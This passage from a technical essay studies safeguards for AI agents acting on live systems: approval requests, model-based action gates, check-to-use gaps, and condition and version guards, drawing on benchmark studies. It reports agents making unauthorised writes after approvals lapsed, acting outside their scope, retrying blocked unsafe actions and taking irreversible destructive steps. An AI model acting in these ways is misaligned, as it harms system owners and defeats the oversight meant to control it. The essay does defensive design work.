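Real agents probably make such errors much less often than the test set suggests. Althoubi also collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. If 1 in 100 real commands were invalid, then among 10,000 commands the checker would catch about 96 errors and wrongly flag 990 valid commands, so only about one alarm in eleven would indicate an actual error.

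More importantly, the checker cannot judge whether a valid command is the right one to run, as Althoubi states. The deletion commands at GitLab and DataTalks.Club used real programs and options, so the checker would presumably have passed both.

Althoubi's experiment with file edits suggests a partial remedy. Edits that identified their target by line number silently damaged the file in 99.1 percent of trials when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, and required an exact and unique match, never caused silent damage. The request at PocketOS identified its volume only by ID, which is much like a line number. If the interface had also required the expected environment, it could have rejected a request that specified "staging" for a production volume.

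Suh and colleagues put a model in front of each action instead. Their system turns recurring desktop tasks into programs, and before every action that changes something, a model looks at the screen and the task and answers whether the action should run now. The check blocks the action when

P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)] ≥ 0.78

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Raising the threshold would block fewer correct actions and let more wrong ones through.

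The test of the check started correct programs from unexpected states, such as a dialog covering the window, and produced 24 actions that the model should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let 17 of them through, and Qwen3.8-27B let 6 through. But Qwen3.8-27B also wrongly interrupted 9 to 25 percent of correct runs, compared with at most 8 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With only 24 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 45 percent. That is too high for this check to be the only protection against an irreversible change.

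### What an approval request should contain

An approver needs the exact action, the premises behind it with the evidence for each, everything the change would affect, and the way back. Microsoft's documentation includes a sample request to restart a service called `prod-api` at 3:47 in the morning. It is better than a bare "Approve?", but it leaves several questions open:

| Part of the request | What the sample gives | What the approver might still ask |
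|---|---|---|
| Action and scope | Restart the service `prod-api` | Will all its copies restart at once, and what depends on them? |
| Premises and evidence | Memory is at 94 percent and has risen since 1:30, with no recent deployment; a restart fixed a similar problem in January | Was January's cause the same? Is the service doing work that a restart would lose? |
| Way back | Nothing | What happens if it doesn't start again? Has anyone saved the evidence in memory? |

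The request could reuse the table of claims suggested earlier for a reviewing model. That table gives the raw output behind each premise and marks the premises that nobody has checked.

Other companies' practices could fill some of the gaps. The mitigation plans from AWS's agent include steps for confirming that a change worked and for reversing it. In *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser require Google's agents to explain which options they considered and rejected. For the replica, a rejected option might be to switch the server off and keep its disk, and an approver who saw it might choose it.

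### Do people review the requests?

Little direct evidence shows whether people who approve changes to live systems study each request or approve out of habit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as the volume of AI-written code grows, reading it line by line tires reviewers and leads to "rubber-stamping". This is the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a measurement, and it concerns code review, not the approval of live changes.

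A sensible person can easily approve a plan that doesn't work, as a demonstration by Google shows. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage in which the agent proposes restarting a program. The engineer finds the plan solid and approves it, but the restart fails, and the agent later traces the fault to an error in a recent configuration change. Trying a restart first was reasonable because it was quick and risked little. Approving a proposal to delete a disk in the same way would be much more dangerous.

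A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are reading an agent's requests. If 98 out of 100 requests are correct, someone who approves all of them without reading will differ from a perfect reviewer in only two decisions. Microsoft advises teams to start in Review mode for two to four weeks and then automate the patterns they consistently approve. This is sensible if the approvers were checking, but if they were clicking out of habit, their approvals are very weak evidence that the agent was right.

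A team can test its approvers by occasionally submitting a request with a known false premise, set up so that approving it changes nothing, and counting how many people refuse it. It can also record whether they opened the evidence. Asking for fewer approvals should leave more time for each one. AWS's *Create approval policies for just-in-time node access with Amazon Q* gives the example of approving access to test machines automatically and requiring two manual approvals for database machines. But two people who read the same request can both accept a false premise in it, so the second approver would be more useful running one of the read-only checks than rereading the text.

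## How do you know the premise still holds when the change is made?

An agent can check a premise at noon and find it true, then make its change at 12:01, after somebody else has made the premise false. The best protection is to have the system test the premise again as part of the write, so that nothing can change between the test and the write. Where the system can't do that, the harness should repeat the check immediately before the write.

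Security engineers call this problem *time of check to time of use*, and the interval between the check and the use is the *check-to-use gap*. Ordinary programs have this gap too, but an agent's is usually longer because the model has to process each result and choose the next action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent tool calls by an agent running GPT-4o. When they fused the two calls into one, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that operate web pages. Waiting for a person's approval can add hours.

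If a record changes at random, once every *T* on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of length *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A record that changes about once an hour has a 0.3 percent chance of changing within 10 seconds and a 39 percent chance of changing during a half-hour wait for approval. Many of those changes won't matter to the agent's action, which makes it harder to choose a good check.

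Programs without AI can fail this way too. In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, disrupted many other services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of a program were applying address plans, which tell customers' software where to find the service. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy's check was correct when made, but the copy then ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached the main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up job then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service in one AWS region.

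### Agents don't reliably check again

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models notice such changes. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the session's location changed after the agent had seen it. The agent could have reopened the page at any time.

| What the agent saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
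| A reminder to check, with a link to the record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

Opus 5 did much better at approving insurance claims, where it rechecked the policy limit without help and got all 10 right. The instructions for that task mentioned the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted the check. On the same claims, Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the current policy appeared on the screen.

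Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found a similar pattern when an approval, or a fact behind it, changed during a task. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised write in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Some of the changes were invisible to the agents, but both models also missed more than half of those their reading tools could have shown them. When the service notified them of the change, the totals fell to 1 and 0.

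In both experiments, agents mostly acted correctly once they saw the new fact. A harness can therefore help by fetching the current values and showing them to the agent just before the write, which works much better than reminding the agent to look. But the fact can still change after the agent has seen it.

### Three guards for one snapshot

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of closing the gap between checking a premise and making the change. In its main example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot of a dataset, making it the version everybody uses. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The snapshot's record is at version 17, and the version number goes up by one whenever somebody changes the record.

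Before the promotion goes through, a guard can test one of three things:

- **Any-change guard:** has anything in the system changed since the agent read the record?
- **Version guard:** is the record still at version 17?
- **Condition guard:** are the facts that make the promotion safe still true?

The guards respond differently to three changes that might happen in the gap:

| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
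|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| A routine audit updates a field, and the record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Somebody writes an unrelated note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion wrong. The condition guard is the only one that blocks that change and allows the other two. In a database, it can be a single command:

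```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK';
```

The lines after `WHERE` are the preconditions. PostgreSQL tests them and changes the row in one operation. If another program is changing the same row, PostgreSQL by default waits for it to finish and then tests the conditions against the new values. If any condition is false, PostgreSQL changes nothing and returns `UPDATE 0`. This isn't an error, so the harness has to read the count and treat zero as a failed precondition. A version guard would replace the last four lines with `AND version = 17`.

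### What happened in PostgreSQL

Zheng and colleagues wrote such commands for 16 operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. They ran 3,520 scripted trials of each method on a real PostgreSQL database. In most trials, a second program deliberately made a change during the gap.

| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
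| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

Checking first was no better than not checking, because the change always came between the check and the write. The 45.5 percent is just the share of trials in which the researchers made a harmful change, and every write in those trials went through. The 80 percent also depends on the study's design, since four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself. A team's figures would depend on what else writes to its records.

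The researchers also ran a test in which changes arrived at random. In one busy setting, with 16 programs writing while the agents paused for 0.3 seconds, 66.0 percent of unchecked writes were unsafe. A separate check immediately before the write cut this to zero in that setting, and to no more than 0.2 percent in any other. So a late check is still worth making when a system doesn't support conditional writes. Web pages are one example. According to Jiang and colleagues, browsers don't let an outside program check a page and act on it in one step, and a last-moment check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

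### Who supplies the version number?

A version guard requires the version number of the record the agent read. The harness can save that number when it returns the record, or the model can include it in its proposed action. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three models both ways. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9 percent of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the harness's number.

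Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. The snapshot then fails validation, which moves the record to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18 and lets the promotion through.

Most of these failures came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7 percent of its proposals, it gave a different number from the one it had read. The models were all small, and larger ones copied more accurately. In a later run, the error rate was 1.1 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.1 percent for Gemma4-31B. Today's leading models would probably do better still, but having the harness record the number takes almost no effort and removes the problem.

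### An old idea from databases

Guards of this kind come from *optimistic concurrency control*, which Zheng and colleagues trace to a 1981 paper by Kung and Robinson. The older approach is to lock the data a program reads so that nobody else can change it. With optimistic control, the program reads and computes without locks, then checks before writing whether anyone has changed what it read, and starts again if they have. This works well when conflicts are rare.

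It also suits agents, because a lock would keep others waiting while the model is running or an approver is away. Many systems already support it. Kubernetes keeps a version number for each object, web servers can accept a change only if the page still matches a given tag, and DynamoDB lets a write include conditions.

An ordinary program can retry a blocked change in milliseconds, but an agent may need several more model calls and a second approval, so blocking an agent unnecessarily does more harm.

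*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a record from changes that undermine a decision. In its example, an agent proposes a refund of £80 when its limit is £100. If somebody lowers the limit to £90, the record's version changes but the refund is still allowed. If the limit drops to £50, the refund is no longer justified. The paper's program stores the conditions behind each pending action and retests only the ones that a change affects.

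### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard had no unsafe writes in the main trials partly because its conditions covered every harmful change the researchers made there. They also tried five hazards outside those conditions, and all five got past it:

| What changed after the agent's read | Condition guard | Version guard |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody promoted a newer snapshot | Missed | Blocked |
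| The approval for a role expired before the agent granted the role | Missed | Blocked |
| Another replacement of the same password began | Missed | Blocked |
| A new job started using the file that the agent was about to delete | Missed | Missed |
| The spare capacity ran out before the agent added workers | Missed | Missed |

The version guard blocked three of these because they changed the record the agent was writing to. It can therefore catch a false premise that nobody thought to list, as long as the relevant fact is in that record. For an irreversible change, using both guards and accepting some unnecessary blocks seems sensible. For a routine change that the team can undo, the condition guard alone would cause fewer interruptions.

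The other two hazards involved changes to a different table, so the version stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues added the missing condition to the file deletion command, so that it also searched the table of references for jobs using the file. This stopped the deletion if a reference was already there. But if another program was still adding the reference when the deletion began, the search could miss it, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials.

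The fix was to make both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else. The deletion then waited, found the new reference and stopped in all 100 trials. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only if every program that adds references also locks the record first.

### When the facts are in different services

The problem is harder when the facts belong to separate services, because no single database can test them all. Lyu and colleagues put the refund limit in a different system from the order and lowered it after the check. A guard that tested only the order's version allowed all 100 invalid refunds. When the final step also tested the limit's version, it rejected all 100. All the trials repeated one scripted case, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

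If the final step can't test the other service's data, that service can issue a reservation. Santos-Grueiro describes a permit that covers one exact change, expires after a short time and works only once. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same operation as the write. A small gap remains, because the permit stays valid until it expires even if the approver has changed their mind.

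For the replica `orders-db-2`, the essential premise was that no backup depended on it. The cloud provider manages both the backups and the deletion, but a typical delete command has no option for "only if no backup uses this server", so the harness would have to reread the backup settings immediately before sending the command. A small gap would remain between the check and the deletion, which is another reason to switch the server off and keep its disk for a while.

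### Approvals can go out of date too

The facts behind an approval may change before the harness acts. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used agent toolkits, run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the outside system.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* compares a one-time approval with one that lapses when the relevant facts change. The 2026 study included 23 proposed actions that should not have gone ahead, given how each case ended. With one-time approval, 15 of them took effect. With approval that could lapse, only one did. In that case, a fact changed after the harness had sent the action but before the outside system had finished it. Approval that could lapse also sent 14 of 43 decisions to people, compared with 5 under one-time approval.

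In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), somebody approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the supplier. The approval should no longer permit the payment. The paper's method also makes each approval valid for one use, so a retry can't pay the invoice twice.

The harness could save the read results the approver saw and repeat the same reads after approval. If a result that matters has changed, the harness would send the request back to the approver with the old and new values side by side.

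### What to tell the agent after a block

A blocked agent may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and varied the message that the agent received:

| Message to the agent | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
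| Which precondition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

These models were small, and stronger ones may need less help. The guard would have stopped the repeated attempts anyway, but each one wastes time. An agent told only that "the version changed" might also read the new version number and resubmit the same action with it. A version guard would then allow the action, even though the snapshot had failed validation.

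## When is it better to act before the diagnosis is complete?

During an outage, a team should often act before it knows the cause, provided it can undo the action. Users have no service while an engineer or agent reads logs, and some remedies work for many different faults. Before an irreversible change, even a fairly slow check is usually worth the delay.

### The case for restoring service first

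*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's reliability book, advises engineers facing a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause. For example, they might divert traffic from a broken cluster, drop requests or switch off parts of the system. The chapter compares this with flight training, where novice pilots learn that flying the plane comes before troubleshooting. Waiting for a diagnosis can also endanger people, such as patients in a hospital that can't open its medication records.

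Generic mitigations are useful because a team can use them without knowing the root cause of a failure. Mace (2020, O'Reilly) argues in *Generic mitigations* that every service should have at least one or two ready. For example, a team can move traffic out of a failing region before it knows why the region is failing. The article's other examples include adding copies of a program and blocking a user whose requests cause failures.

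Some invented figures show how much time this can save. Suppose that the shop whose payments failed after a deployment loses $1,000 a minute. Diagnosing the fault takes 20 minutes and repairing it takes 3. Rolling back the deployment also takes 3 minutes and has a 70 percent chance of restoring payments. If the team diagnoses first, the outage lasts 23 minutes and costs $23,000. If it rolls back first and diagnoses only when that fails, the expected outage is

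3 + 0.3 × (20 + 3) = 9.9 minutes

which costs $9,900. Rolling back first shortens the average outage whenever its chance of working is above 3/23, or about 13 percent.

Rolling back first saves time mostly by avoiding a slow diagnosis, but one agent tested by Bi and colleagues took less than a minute per case. If an agent could finish the whole diagnosis in one minute, the outage would last 4 minutes with diagnosis first and an expected 4.2 minutes with rollback first. The case for acting first should therefore weaken as agents get faster, if their diagnoses are right.

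A mitigation has premises even when it doesn't depend on the cause of the outage. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 15-minute worldwide YouTube outage in 2016. Google's engineers tried to shed load (turn away some requests), but the risky procedure caused a cascade of further failures. The paper concludes that a mitigation's risk should be in proportion to the outage's severity, and that teams should test their recovery procedures before an emergency. Some premises still need to be checked during the outage. For example, moving traffic to another region assumes that the region has room for it, which an engineer can check in seconds by reading its current load.

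Google's advice also has two limits that help prevent permanent losses. Engineers should save logs and other evidence, which an early restart can erase. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system may be better than letting it run, although this temporarily makes the outage worse.

### Weighing a check against the delay

The earlier section on auditing premises compared the cost of a read with the loss it would prevent, assuming that the read would certainly expose a false premise. Real checks miss some errors, so a more general rule is to check first when

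*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the premise is false, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss the team would then avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking, including the delay. In this example, all the figures are invented, and *c* is two minutes of an outage that costs $1,000 a minute:

| | Deleting a database | Restarting a service |
|---|---|---|
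| *p*, chance that the premise is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *d*, chance that the check reveals it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *L*, loss avoided | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| *p* × *d* × *L* | $40,000 | $200 |
| *c*, cost of checking | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Better choice | Check | Act |

Teams rarely know *p*. Sandbox error rates don't carry over to a live system, and *p* depends heavily on how complete the agent's evidence is.

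Past incidents are also a poor guide to risk. *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, objects to Google's lesson that a mitigation's risk should match the severity of the outage. A mitigation can go wrong even if it was the best choice given what the engineers knew, or work despite being reckless.

The decision often doesn't require an accurate estimate. With the other figures unchanged, the team should check before the deletion if *p* is above 0.25 percent, and before the restart only if *p* is above 50 percent. Almost any honest guess falls between these thresholds. The guess matters more for a change that could lose about $50,000. If *p* is 3 percent, the check is worth $1,200 and the team should act without it. If *p* is 8 percent, the check is worth $3,200 and the team should check first.

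The value of *d* depends on what the check looks at. For the replica `orders-db-2`, *d* was close to zero for rereading the connection log and close to one for opening the backup log.

The rule also ignores false alarms. A check can wrongly report that a true premise is false, which stops a change that should have gone ahead. If *f* is the chance of this and *B* is the resulting loss, the condition becomes

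*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose *f* is 0.1. If wrongly holding back the deletion costs $20,000, the right side is $3,900 and the check is still worthwhile. If the deletion is the only way to end a long outage and holding it back costs $500,000, the right side is $49,500, which is more than the check is worth. The team would then need a more reliable check or a different way to restore service.

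FixedBench showed that agents make this kind of error, leaving faults unrepaired after an earlier fix had failed. The error can be especially harmful during an outage, because people may stop looking for a fault that an agent has wrongly reported as closed, and the losses then continue until somebody notices.

### Do agents fix faults they have misdiagnosed?

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live test applications running on Kubernetes, with causes ranging from wrong settings to simulated disk errors. Each agent submitted a diagnosis and then tried to repair the system, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A language model graded the diagnoses, and programs checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy. Depending on the agent and the conditions, 38.1 to 72.6 percent of diagnoses were correct and 40.4 to 78.5 percent of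 repairs succeeded.

This table gives the results without added noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault). STRATUS is an agent built for this kind of work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses | Fixed after a correct diagnosis | Fixed after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
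| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

These figures imply that, depending on the agent, 16 to 32 percent of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked, though it didn't understand why. In other cases it saw that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

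The results are good evidence that an agent can sometimes fix a fault without diagnosing it correctly. On 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks, Claude Code diagnosed the fault correctly in 38.5 percent of runs but fixed it in 74.4 percent. Every agent still succeeded much more often when its diagnosis was correct, though part of that gap is probably because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

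These results don't show that agents can skip read-only diagnosis. Agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair attempt, and they had usually investigated a good deal before acting on a wrong theory. Wrong theories led to extra repair attempts and therefore extra writes, each of which could have made things worse.

### Undo and retry

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that finding the root cause is "not on the critical path of mitigation", because a team can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part of it is broken. Their system uses four agents, one each to detect faults, diagnose them, attempt repairs and undo the writes made by failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read.

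Before each repair, the system records the current state and computes a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them in reverse order and can try another plan. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program version raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15.

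Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting value, but the proof covers only the moments between repairs and assumes that every undo is exact. While severity is at 30, users have a worse outage than before the agent started, and undoing the change doesn't bring back the payments that failed in the meantime.

They tested the contribution of each part with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated faults:

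| Variant | Solved on AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Solved on ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Retrying helped on both sets, but undoing helped only on AIOpsLab, where it made a difference of six problems. On ITBench, restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts in 8 of the 18 problems, so the agent seldom made a change that needed undoing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such restarts may not work on real faults that persist.

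Newer models may need the undo less. In SREGym, where both systems ran on Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS fixed slightly more faults than Claude Code without noise (78.5 versus 75.6 percent). Clark and colleagues attribute this advantage to undoing and retrying. With noise, STRATUS fixed far fewer (61.1 versus 76.3 percent). The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undoing changes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 survey, lists this kind of rollback among several practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

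STRATUS requires an undo for every action it allows. It rejects some destructive commands and makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. But its rules may miss some destructive commands, and restoring saved settings doesn't reverse changes inside an application or effects on outsiders, such as an email a customer has already read.

An undo in STRATUS could also erase changes made by an engineer or a scheduled job, as in the experiment by Waghmare and Sufi. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents write at a time, but this lock doesn't block writes from anyone or anything else.

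The severity score also doesn't count damage that raises no alert. If an agent switched off `orders-db-2` and this stopped the nightly backups, STRATUS would probably keep the change.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Most tests give the agent one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty overlapping faults over an hour into each of three live test applications, then ran for another half hour without new ones. On average, about six faults were active at once, and at most eleven. The harness started the agent every two minutes with the full history of alerts. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it, so a correct repair could come too late.

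For each fault, an agent could earn a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for naming the faulty service and the exact setting or code responsible, and a third for repairing it in time. The researchers compared ten methods, nine of which ran on both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, two cheaper models. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and prompts a model for a diagnosis and a repair, scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. Runbook, a script that uses no model, came second with 33.5.

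No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that was rejected. It finally rolled back the deployment two minutes before the fault was scheduled to end. In another run with the same type of fault, Keep-agent rolled back within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Rolling back early was the better choice in both cases.

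The faults' short lifetimes probably explain much of the low repair rate. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, repaired 0.6 percent of faults in the full test. With the same model, when faults stayed until the end of the run, it repaired 50 percent in runs with five faults and 18.3 percent in runs with ten. Other conditions differed too, so the number of faults isn't the only possible reason.

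Tian and colleagues also counted the user requests that failed or were slow, as a percentage of the total in a run where nobody intervened. A figure above 100 percent means users were worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The last column gives the share of actions that reached beyond the services affected by the incident the agent said it was fixing.

| Method and model | Faults repaired in time | User harm compared with no action | Actions out of scope |
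|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook, no model | 2.4% | 111.0% | 2.8% |
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | 92.1% | 1.4% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 100.8% | 34.9% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 150.5% | 1.5% |
| OpsMem, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 124.3% | 20.0% |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 92.8% | No actions |

Across all 19 combinations of method and model, user harm ranged from 77.4 to 150.5 percent of the no-action level, and seven combinations exceeded 100 percent. But this measure appears to be very noisy. ORBIT took no actions, so its figure should have been close to 100 percent. OpsMem took only five actions in three runs, yet its figure was 124.3 percent. Some of the harm attributed to agents may therefore be due to chance, and each application had only one no-action recording for comparison.

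The out-of-scope rates, which don't depend on that comparison, ranged from zero to 34.9 percent, and ReAct had the highest rate with each model. An out-of-scope action affects a service that the agent had no stated reason to change, though it isn't necessarily harmful. A harness could block most of these actions by limiting each approved repair to the services in its incident.

Runbook, which restarted, rolled back or enlarged services according to a fixed table of alerts, also did poorly. Only 4 of its 179 actions reached the faulty service of a fault that later recovered through a repair. In the article by Walcer and colleagues, Google recommends automatic mitigation when a clear signal identifies the failure. But in SRE-Marathon, 39 to 76 percent of the alerts fitted more than one active fault.

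### Training an agent to choose

An agent could also learn when to act and when to check. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model called SURE-Act to direct another agent. At each turn, it picks one of four options: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a change that the agent can undo, or make one that it can't. It chooses the option with the highest predicted value of

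chance of success − λ × cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η set how much costs and critical errors count, respectively. This is close to the rule above, except that a search's value comes from its effect on the rest of the task.

An agent's log shows only the option it chose. To learn where the other options would have led, the researchers copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted option in a separate copy, and let the agent finish the task each time. This gave them 3,115 outcomes for training.

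SURE-Act raised the scores of three small Qwen3 models by 2 to 6 points out of 100 on new kinds of tasks. For the two smaller models, the gain could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for differences between kinds of tasks. Critical errors also rose slightly in every case where the researchers reported them. One possible reason is that both weights were set to 1, so an unauthorised irreversible action counted the same as one failed task. The penalty for such an action should be far larger on a live database.

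SURE-Act was also poor at choosing when to read. One analysis of its mistakes included 53 decision points where a search was the best option, and SURE-Act chose a reversible change at every one. In a separate comparison, a rule that always searched scored only 0.017 below SURE-Act on the value formula, while a rule that always made an irreversible change scored 0.22 below. Searching is therefore a reasonable default when nobody is waiting, and there seems to be little reason yet to let SURE-Act decide about live systems.

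Only the second set of tests, on simulated customer service, included the option of handing the matter to a person. SURE-Act chose that option in all 6,771 decisions because of a flaw in the grading. The researchers had cut the other options short before the task finished, and the grader scored every unfinished task as zero. It remains unknown whether an agent can learn when to escalate.

### Reversible and irreversible writes

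Before making a reversible write on an incomplete diagnosis, a team should save the evidence the write would destroy, check the few premises that could make the outage worse if they are false, and decide what result would lead it to undo the change. If the first attempt fails, undoing it before the next one keeps the system in a state that somebody understands.

For an irreversible write, the team can often make checking cheaper by restoring service some other way first. In the earlier example, a service stopped because its cloud account had reached a storage quota, and an agent proposed deleting an "unused" volume. With the same invented figures, if finding the volume's owner takes an hour at $1,000 a minute, the check would cost $60,000. That is more than the $40,000 it is worth, so by the rule the team should delete the volume unchecked. But if the team can buy a larger quota in five minutes,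 the service comes back and the hour of checking no longer prolongs the outage. The team can then ask the owner, and learn that the accounts department needs the volume every quarter.

Reversibility is still only a rough guide to the size of *L*. Deleting temporary files is irreversible but may lose nothing of value. Moving traffic can overload a second region within minutes, even though the move is easy to reverse.

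Sometimes waiting causes irreversible damage. If a faulty program is emailing customers' records to the wrong people, every minute of delay exposes more records, and those disclosures can't be undone. The team should stop the program at once, even if doing so loses unsaved work and nobody yet knows what went wrong.
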